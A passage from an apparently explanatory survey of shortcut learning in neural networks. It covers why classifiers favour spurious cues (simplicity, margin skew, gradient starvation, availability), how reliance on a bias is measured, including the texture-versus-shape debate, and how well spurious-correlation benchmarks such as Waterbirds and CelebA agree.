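No cue dominated to the same degree on the faces, but all three types of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These cues together did not account for the networks' 100% accuracy on diagonal images, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue. The order varied little between runs or types of network, which suggests that it depends mainly on the cues.

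A network may use only one of the cues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and co-authors that paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. The trained networks relied only on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this.

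### Do simple cues have more solutions?

Scimeca and colleagues looked for the cause in parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings fit a diagonal training set perfectly, some by using colour and others by using orientation. If far more of them use colour, training from a random starting point is more likely to reach one that does.

They tested this idea on ResNet-20. To obtain networks that used an unpopular cue, they trained on all combinations, labelled by that cue. They then made three comparisons:

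- Flatness. Around a colour solution, the loss on the diagonal data rose slowly as the weights changed. Around an orientation solution it rose steeply.
- Basins of attraction. They shifted a trained network's weights by a random amount and trained it again on diagonal data. Colour networks still used colour after large shifts, whereas networks that had used another cue drifted towards colour.
- Connecting paths. They joined a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of settings that all fit the diagonal data. Colour remained the dominant cue until near the orientation end.

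They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to explain why colour solutions would be more common. Earlier theoretical work had found that randomly chosen weights produce a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the function's complexity and a > 0 and b are constants. Complex functions should therefore be rare.

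Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used a substitute. They varied the width of ResNet-20 and recorded how many parameters it needed to fit each cue's labels with a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried could fit orientation, which needed more than 273,000.

This is the same order in which ResNet-20 relied on the cues. But four cues have only 24 possible orders, so the match could be chance, and the basins of attraction put shape ahead of scale. The number of parameters a convolutional network needs measures what is simple for that kind of network, which may not be simple in general. The formula also gives an upper limit for randomly drawn weights, not the probability that gradient descent will find a solution. The evidence that networks favour simple cues is therefore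 stronger than the evidence that the number of solutions is the reason.

### Why simplicity helps until the bias shifts

A preference for simple rules is normally an advantage. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out the standard argument. Suppose a learner returns the shortest rule that fits all n training examples, and this rule takes k bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

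(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.7% for a 100-bit rule and 7% for a 1,000-bit rule. There are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit 10,000 examples by luck.

Suppose that on a diagonal training set the colour rule takes 100 bits and the shape rule 1,000. The learner returns the colour rule because it is shorter. The guarantee holds for new images from the same source, but it doesn't cover images in which colour and shape disagree. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models that solve nested problems step by step. If an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, a model that can read all the earlier steps can learn to copy that result.

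*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Examples that conflict with a shortcut increase the shortcut's total. Suppose the animal rule is always right but takes 900 bits more to describe than the background rule. If the background rule is right on 95% of examples (ρ = 0.95), correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the animal rule has the shorter total once there are more than about 3,100 examples. At ρ = 0.999, the animal rule needs about 79,000 examples to have the shorter total, and at ρ = 1 the background rule's total is always shorter.

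On this account, more data can also do harm. If the bias is the more complicated cue but improves predictions slightly, the improvement outweighs the extra bits only when the dataset is large. In tests on partly synthetic data, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between cues in the same order as an ideal compressor.

"Simple" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics, and slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. It also mentions the possibility that networks just learn the most frequent patterns, and that these tend to be simple in natural data.

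### A linear example with numbers

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) argues that simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. In the tasks it studied, classifiers used the bias, which was right only some of the time, even though the signal always gave the right label and a linear rule could use it.

Let s measure how frog-like an animal looks, with positive values for frogs and negative ones for birds. Let b be +1 for a swamp and −1 for sky. A linear classifier computes the score w_S·s + w_B·b and predicts "frog" if the score is positive. Many choices of weights can separate the frogs from the birds in a training set. Under certain conditions, gradient descent with logistic loss eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently,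 this classifier has the smallest w_S² + w_B² among those that give every frog a score of at least 1 and every bird a score of at most −1.

If every frog has s = 1 and every bird has s = −1, the solution is w_S = 1 and w_B = 0, so the classifier ignores the background however strong the spurious correlation is. But s varies in real photographs because animals differ and some are half hidden. Suppose the hardest photographs with typical backgrounds have s = ±0.5, while the hardest with atypical backgrounds have s = ±2.

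| Photograph | s | b | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, swamp (training) | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frog, sky (training) | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bird, sky (training) | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bird, swamp (training) | −2 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| Half-hidden frog, sky (test) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |

Using the signal alone requires w_S = 2, which puts the boundary 0.5 away from the nearest example. To find the maximum-margin classifier, set the scores of both training frogs to exactly 1:

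0.5·w_S + w_B = 1 and 2·w_S − w_B = 1.

Adding the equations gives 2.5·w_S = 2, so w_S = 0.8 and w_B = 0.6. The sum of squares falls from 4 to 1 and the margin doubles from 0.5 to 1. Both classifiers label every training photograph correctly, but the second labels any frog against the sky with s below 0.75 as a bird, including the half-hidden frog.

The hardest conflicting photographs are likely to be easier than the hardest aligned ones simply because there are fewer conflicting photographs. If one photograph in 100 is hard, the 950 aligned photographs in the earlier training set include about ten hard ones. The 50 conflicting photographs have a 60% chance of including no hard ones.

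Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. They measured it on handwritten digits and found that a classifier using only the signal needed larger weights as the training set grew. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger sets contain rarer and harder examples. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the conflicting examples by the signal alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. When b is ±1, they prove that

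1 − 2√r ≤ w_B ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the limits are 0 and 3, and w_B is 0.6. As the conflicting examples disappear, r approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. When r = 1, the upper limit is 0.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also attributes shortcuts to the preference for large margins. It proposes training for uniform margins (equal scores for all examples) and proves that, in one linear setting, the classifier then uses only the signal. This works when the signal is equally strong in every example. In the table above, the signal's strength varies, and the classifier with uniform scores is the one that uses the background.

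A network can favour a shortcut even when its loss does not reward ever larger margins. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show this for a linear network trained with squared error. The data form clusters, such as the four groups of frogs and birds. If the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. For σ² = 0.5, an aligned cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and a conflicting one with 2.5% gets 0.05. For σ² = 0.001, both weights are close to 1, so the majority dominates only when examples within a cluster vary.

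### Shortcuts learned early

Training would reach the maximum-margin classifier only after unlimited time. Nagarajan and colleagues identify a second effect, statistical skew, which arises because training stops before then. At the first step every example has about the same influence, so gradient descent increases w_B in proportion to 2ρ − 1. If s = ±1 for every example and ρ = 0.95, w_B increases by 90% as much as w_S. The maximum-margin solution for these data has w_B = 0, but the ratio of w_B to w_S shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the ratio at step 1,000 would not halve until about step 1,000,000.

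To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a bias that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then repeated the aligned images until there were ten for every conflicting one. Repeating an image does not change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the bias. This happened with both digits and small colour photographs.

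A related explanation is that a network learns little from examples it already classifies correctly and confidently. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. At m = 0 this is 0.5, and at m = 5 it is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. Once the background alone gives the aligned photographs a score of 5, they contribute very little to learning what a frog looks like. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

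*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a linearised network where two features interact, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In a demonstration with two classes of points on a plane, a small shift made the classes separable by horizontal position alone, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not help. The paper notes that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature stays reliable at test time, because it prevents the network from fitting weaker features that may be accidental.

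### How easily a network can extract a cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with two cues, one correct 90% of the time and the other less often. They made the less predictive cue more available by scaling up its values, then compared how much each network relied on it with how much a statistically optimal classifier would.

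With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the less predictive cue. At 85% predictivity and 64-fold amplification, the excess reliance on that cue grew with network depth. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

As a rough rule, their theory for two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) predicts that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. Here a is the cue's amplification and μ is its average distance from the class boundary in standard deviations, which is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less accurate cue once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes tightly clustered classes, so this threshold is only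 a rough guide.

The result for linear models doesn't contradict the frog example, because the two settings differ. Hermann and colleagues used overlapping classes to examine whether rescaling a cue changes a model's reliance on it beyond what is optimal. In the frog example, the classes are separable and each group has a different distribution of hard cases.

In images, a cue's size affects its availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, networks recognised more birds on unusual backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026)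 proposes that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance. In the paper's images of coloured digits, the two main directions of variation among the pixels mostly encoded colour.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What favours the shortcut | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The bias allows a shorter rule than the signal | A more complicated bias, or more conflicting examples |
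| Geometric skew | The hardest aligned examples are harder than the hardest conflicting ones | Hard conflicting examples |
| Statistical skew | Aligned examples outnumber conflicting ones and training stops early | Equal numbers, even by repetition, or much longer training |
| Gradient starvation | The bias soon gives most examples a high score | A loss that keeps these examples influential |
| Availability | The bias is large or prominent in the input | A smaller or fainter bias |

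The explanations are compatible, but some experiments fit one better than another. The colour of a large circle is no simpler than the colour of a small square, so simplicity does not obviously explain the result with the two objects. Repeating aligned images changes neither the geometry nor the complexity of the cues. The card-sorting result cannot come from a statistical skew in favour of colour, because every cue agreed with the label equally often.

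The remedy can depend on why a network favours one cue over another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures often learn from a few low-frequency components, the coarse patterns in an image, although the many high-frequency components predict the label better. If the reason is gradient starvation, changing the loss might be enough. If the coarse patterns are easier to extract, filtering the images would be more direct.

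### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Most of the theory above treats networks as linear or nearly linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a nonlinear network with two layers of weights. Both layers are trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples.

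Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR), so neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a share ρ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

Early in training, the shortcut and the signal both grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a head start of roughly a factor of √d because it correlates with the label directly. The network soon predicts from the shortcut alone. The aligned examples then have high scores and small gradients, which suppresses the signal's growth. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones after the number of steps it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut.

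The proof requires the conflicting share, λ = 1 − ρ, to shrink faster than 1/log d. It also assumes fresh examples at every step and covers a limited training time. In simulations with a larger, constant λ, the shortcut grew, overshot and shrank. Some units then learned XOR, but others kept the shortcut, so the network never fully lost it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the signal's growth rate for a single idealised unit that has already learned the shortcut. The rate is 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that conflict. It is 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.014 when 0.1% do, so the signal grows about 29 times more slowly in the second case.

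### When a stronger shortcut helped

Chou and Hoang (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to say whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Each training set had 16,384 examples, and each network trained for up to 15,000 passes through them. A run counted as a success if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 examples in a test set where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

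The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the list.

| Network | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.70 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At ρ = 0.90, both one-layer and two-layer networks first learned the shortcut. Chou and Hoang suggest that the aligned examples then had almost no loss and stopped influencing the weights, so the conflicting examples determined further updates. By the end of training, conflicting examples produced about 17 times as much gradient as aligned ones in the networks with two layers and two heads. The ratio was also about 9 or more in the one-layer networks, but they kept using the shortcut, perhaps because they had no spare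 capacity for a second rule. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at ρ = 0.90, but 15 of those 21 later fell back towards the shortcut. The effect of depth depended on the task. When the label was the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut was the same remainder for the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 27% for the best two-layer network.

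Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates, meaning larger steps in gradient descent, reduced reliance on the bias across several image datasets, including Waterbirds and coloured digits. They attribute part of the effect to conflicting examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence. These examples also matter in Chou and Hoang's account.

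The XOR proof and the parity experiment are compatible because their conditions differ. The proof covers the case where the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero and training lasts just long enough to learn XOR. At ρ = 0.90, Chou and Hoang's networks had about 1,600 conflicting examples and could revisit them thousands of times. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a constant conflicting share, a network also learns the shortcut first and the signal later.

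The two papers differ on whether the shortcut ever helps. In the XOR task, networks readily learn the signal without a shortcut, so adding one can only interfere. In the parity task, the two-layer networks rarely learned the rule from balanced data, where the shortcut carried no information that could mislead them. On an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in every run at ρ = 0.50, so imbalance could not raise their success rate. Imbalance may therefore help only when the signal is hard to learn by itself. The benefit must also disappear somewhere between ρ = 0.90 and ρ = 1, a range Chou and Hoang did not test, because a diagonal training set has no conflicting examples to discourage the network from using the shortcut.

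## How can a model's reliance on a bias be measured?

Since accuracy on a random test set does not show which cue a network uses, researchers compare its accuracy across groups, or edit the inputs and check which edits change its answers. Both approaches have led to conclusions that later work disputed, including the claim that image networks rely on texture instead of shape.

### Three scores from one table

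Suppose a developer tests three models on frogs and birds and gets these accuracies. The in-distribution figures assume that 95% of animals have their typical background.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, swamp (aligned) | 99% | 84% | 72% |
| Bird, sky (aligned) | 99% | 82% | 72% |
| Frog, sky (conflicting) | 90% | 80% | 94% |
| Bird, swamp (conflicting) | 60% | 78% | 70% |
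| In-distribution accuracy | 97.8% | 82.8% | 72.5% |
| Unbiased accuracy | **87%** | 81% | 77% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | **78%** | 70% |
| Accuracy on conflicting examples | 75% | 79% | **82%** |

Model A has the highest unbiased accuracy, Model B the highest worst-group accuracy and Model C the highest accuracy on conflicting examples. Unbiased accuracy is what the developer can expect if all four groups become equally common, so that background and animal are unrelated. Accuracy on conflicting examples is what to expect if the association reverses completely. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any mix of the four groups can produce, which is 78% for Model B.

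Model C looks best only because the last score ignores aligned examples. Real methods can produce the same pattern. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, a corrective method called LearnedMixin raised unbiased accuracy on Biased MNIST from 72.1% to 78.2% at ρ = 0.995, but it classified only 17.5% of the aligned digits correctly. Its accuracy on conflicting digits works out to about 85%, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed its poor accuracy on aligned digits.

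The scores also require different labels. Worst-group accuracy requires the task label and the bias value of every test example. Accuracy on conflicting examples requires only the task labels and knowledge of which examples conflict. Unbiased accuracy normally requires full group labels too, but if the developer can build a test set in which the groups are equally common, it equals the ordinary average accuracy on that set.

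Worst-group accuracy is the noisiest of the three measures because it is the lowest of the group scores and depends on one group's examples. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all four groups and each had 50 test examples, the lowest measured score would average about 74%. Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy only while the examples within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell considerably when the mix of species within the smallest groups changed.

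### Changing the input

A tester who has no photographs of frogs in the sky can alter existing photographs instead. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two tests that use altered examples. In the first, the tester changes the bias and keeps the signal, for example by replacing the swamp behind a frog. The correct label stays the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the background. In the second, the tester changes or removes the signal and keeps everything else. Accuracy should then fall. If it doesn't, the model must be using some other cue, which this test doesn't identify. Both tests require labelled examples and a way to change one cue without affecting the other.

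Deleting a cue is a weaker test than replacing it with a contradictory one. The linear classifier in the previous section gave each photograph a score of 0.8·s + 0.6·b and answered "frog" if the score was positive. A half-hidden frog in a swamp (s = 0.5, b = 1) scores 1. If the tester blanks out the background (b = 0), the score falls to 0.4 but the answer is still "frog", which wrongly suggests that the background doesn't matter. If the tester pastes in a sky (b = −1), the score is −0.2 and the answer becomes "bird". If the tester blanks out the frog and keeps the swamp, the score is 0.6 and the classifier still answers "frog".

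Object removal works the same way. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which keyboards nearly always appear with monitors. Removing the monitor lowers the score for "keyboard", while removing the keyboard leaves that score high. The tester needs the outline of each object and a program that fills the hole plausibly, because an odd-looking fill may itself lower accuracy. Removing an unrelated object of similar size would show how much of the drop comes from the editing. Background swaps have a similar weakness, because the cut-out object can have visible edges or the wrong lighting for its new scene.

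Text is easier to edit cleanly. To test a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, people can reverse a review's meaning with a few changes, such as turning a fact into a hope, adding sarcasm or altering the star rating. Most of the words stay the same, so a model that relies on the overall mix of words tends to keep its old answer. Another test uses sentences that share words but differ in meaning. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on shared words will conclude that it does.

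### Do image networks go by texture?

The best-known test of conflicting cues uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made these images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They showed people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet 1,280 such images, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures and covering 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time and AlexNet 42.9%, the highest of the four networks.

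The training data made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the right class was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, so local patterns predict ImageNet labels well enough to serve as a shortcut. When they trained and tested the network on repainted photographs, the figure was 10.0%.

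In 2025, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged both the test and its conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They pointed out that the "textures" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the whole picture, including the background, so texture covered more area than shape. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

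They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
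|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

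But the edits were not equally strong. By their own measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, whereas smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the texture. A larger loss of accuracy could reflect the harsher edit. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, made this objection and proposed a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

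1 − J(edited images) / J(original images).

If J falls from 4 to 1, for instance, the damage is 0.75. When the edits did equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. This supports the original claim of a texture bias.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled grid with a smoother warp, so the reversal does not come from the new scale alone. In their first comparison, before matching for damage, blurring already hurt four of the five networks more than warping. Blurring also removes some shape information, so part of its effect may not be due to texture. They fitted the reference features, which had up to 512 dimensions, to only 800 images, so the original images may look better separated than they really are.

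A third study, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), supports Burgert and colleagues. It found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image was supposed to show. The original score also ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Restricting the set of possible labels also changes the score. Convolutional networks averaged 4% accuracy for shape and 21% for texture with the full set of labels, but 20% and 30% with a restricted set. Calculated from these averages, shape's share rises from 16% to 40%.

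Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images, half showing only a shape and half only a texture. They score a network by how high it ranks the right label, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, close to balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original. However, the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue it follows when the two conflict.

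For cross-bias generalisation, which cue a model follows when cues disagree matters more than how much accuracy it loses when a cue is removed, because a bias shift changes how cues are paired and does not remove them. A network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still lose more accuracy when shape is removed than when texture is, so the 2018 and 2025 results are compatible. However, the original images are a poor way to measure the preference, and the large effect of training data is a reason not to treat texture bias as a fixed property of convolutional networks.

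### Substitutes for an unbiased test set

Collections of real photographs and videos rarely contain enough unusual pairings of label and bias to fill every group. Bahng and colleagues used three substitutes in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, but each mixes the bias shift with something else.

To test for texture bias in photographs, researchers sorted images from nine broad ImageNet classes into clusters of similar texture. They then measured accuracy for every combination of class and cluster with more than ten images, and averaged the results with equal weight. A network that relied on texture should do worse on rare combinations and so have a lower average. ResNet-18 scored 90.8% on the ordinary test and 88.8% on this one.

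The drop of two points is hard to interpret. BagNet-18, which was restricted to small patches so that it would rely on texture, fell by only 1.8 points, from 67.7% to 65.9%. A network trained on repainted photographs fell by the same amount. If the drop measured reliance on texture, the two drops should have differed clearly. The rarest combinations, which would be the most informative, are missing because they have too few images. A combination with 11 images has a standard error of up to 15 points. Rare combinations may also be hard for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

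In one video experiment, networks learned to recognise ten actions from Kinetics, a collection of ordinary clips, and were then tested on Mimetics, in which a mime artist performs actions without the usual objects or scenery. The accuracy of a network designed to use motion fell from 54.5% on Kinetics to 18.9% on Mimetics. The accuracy of a network that could not combine information across frames fell from 50.7% to 18.4%. The similar scores suggest that the first network had learned little about motion that it could use on Mimetics.

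But a mime doesn't meet the 2020 definition of a bias shift, because the context is removed instead of being paired with a different action. This changes the frequency of the bias values as well as their relation to the label. The performer, clothing and setting also differ, and someone pretending to hit a ball may move differently from someone hitting one, so a network that recognised real movements perfectly could still lose accuracy. Filming people playing football beside a swimming pool would be a closer test, because the pool would suggest the wrong action.

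The third substitute, ImageNet-A, is a set of web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Some errors come from misleading surroundings, such as labelling a bee as a hummingbird because it is on a hummingbird feeder, but the set includes many kinds of failure. Choosing images by one network's errors also favours networks that merely make different errors. Suppose two networks each misclassify 20% of photographs, and their errors are unrelated. The first network scores 0% on the photographs it misclassified, and the second scores 80% on them, even if both rely on the background equally.

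### Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

Most comparisons of training methods use datasets whose bias is already labelled. Several datasets share the name Colored MNIST. The two-class version used in earlier examples has many deliberately wrong labels, while other versions use all ten digits and correct labels. A score of 72% is therefore close to the best possible for a shape-only model on the two-class version, but poor on the others.

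In the Waterbirds dataset, birds are cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. In the version described in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), 95% of the 4,795 training pictures have a background that matches the bird, which leaves 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. That version's validation set has only 13 water birds on land, so one picture changes that group's accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points.

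CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair. Gender is the bias, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. This bias and the one in the frog example are both called spurious correlations, but they work differently. Only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so a model given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond", which is right 85% of the time. Gender is useful only in combination with other evidence, for instance when a man's hair colour is unclear.

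These datasets were still in regular use in late 2026. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on all three and on the CivilComments text dataset. A newer benchmark, UrbanCars, has two biases. As *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) explains, each picture combines a car with a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, and both are correlated with the label. Two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them.

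### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that a training method's results on one benchmark often don't carry over to another, which matters to developers who use benchmarks to choose a method. In scores another group had published for 22 training methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and the 22 methods' worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

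Bell and colleagues then examined eight benchmarks using three criteria:

- Ordinary training should fail on some groups. They measured how much an ERM model's accuracy varied between groups.
- The benchmark should separate good methods from bad ones. They measured how much worst-group accuracy varied between methods.
- The benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem.

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. For this they introduced K, which compares an ERM model with a second model trained to give more weight to examples from small groups:

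K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ERM model) ].

If the reweighted model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a test image's correct label and the ERM model assigns 0.2, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. A large K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is a major source of difficulty. As expected, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bias and label in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

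The two spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows, and higher values are better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Fit with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
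| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG met none of the criteria. Ordinary training did about equally well in all its groups, so there was nothing for a corrective method to fix. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third. NICO++ had a K of −0.47, which means reweighting made the worst group's correct labels less probable. The spurious correlation is therefore not what makes NICO++ difficult, so its disagreement with Waterbirds is less surprising than it seems.

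The study is more convincing about which benchmarks clearly fail than about how the rest rank. It sets no numerical threshold for passing. Waterbirds and Citybirds tie for the best fit with similar benchmarks, but Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, which Bell and colleagues made as a check. The two have the same K and would be expected to rank methods alike, which may have raised both scores. K also requires group labels, so a developer cannot calculate it for a bias they have not identified.

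Bell and colleagues recommend that developers find the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data and use the method that did best on it. On six of the eight datasets in their trials, this beat using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, but three of the six gains were under one point, and on one dataset it did 3.6 points worse. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its labels reduce gender to two categories assigned by an outside annotator.

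### Finding a bias that nobody has labelled

All the group scores assume that someone knows which cue to check. Newer tools search a trained model for candidates. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use only the model, some held-out images and their ordinary class labels. For the class "land bird", their method works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the model classifies as land birds and cut them into patches.
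2. Break down the network's internal responses to the patches into about ten recurring components, called concepts. One might respond to feathers and another to trees.
3. For each land bird the model missed, and each water bird it took for a land bird, calculate the small change in the internal responses that would most improve the answer.
4. Record which concepts this change switches on or off.

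A land bird that the model missed still looks like a land bird, so the model probably missed it because the usual background was absent. The correction should then switch the background concept on. For a water bird that the model mistook for a land bird, the correction should switch the concept off. The bias score is the average of the rates at which these two changes occur. If corrections switch a concept on for 70% of the missed land birds and off for 60% of the water birds mistaken for land birds, its score is 0.65, which is above the 0.55 threshold for flagging it.

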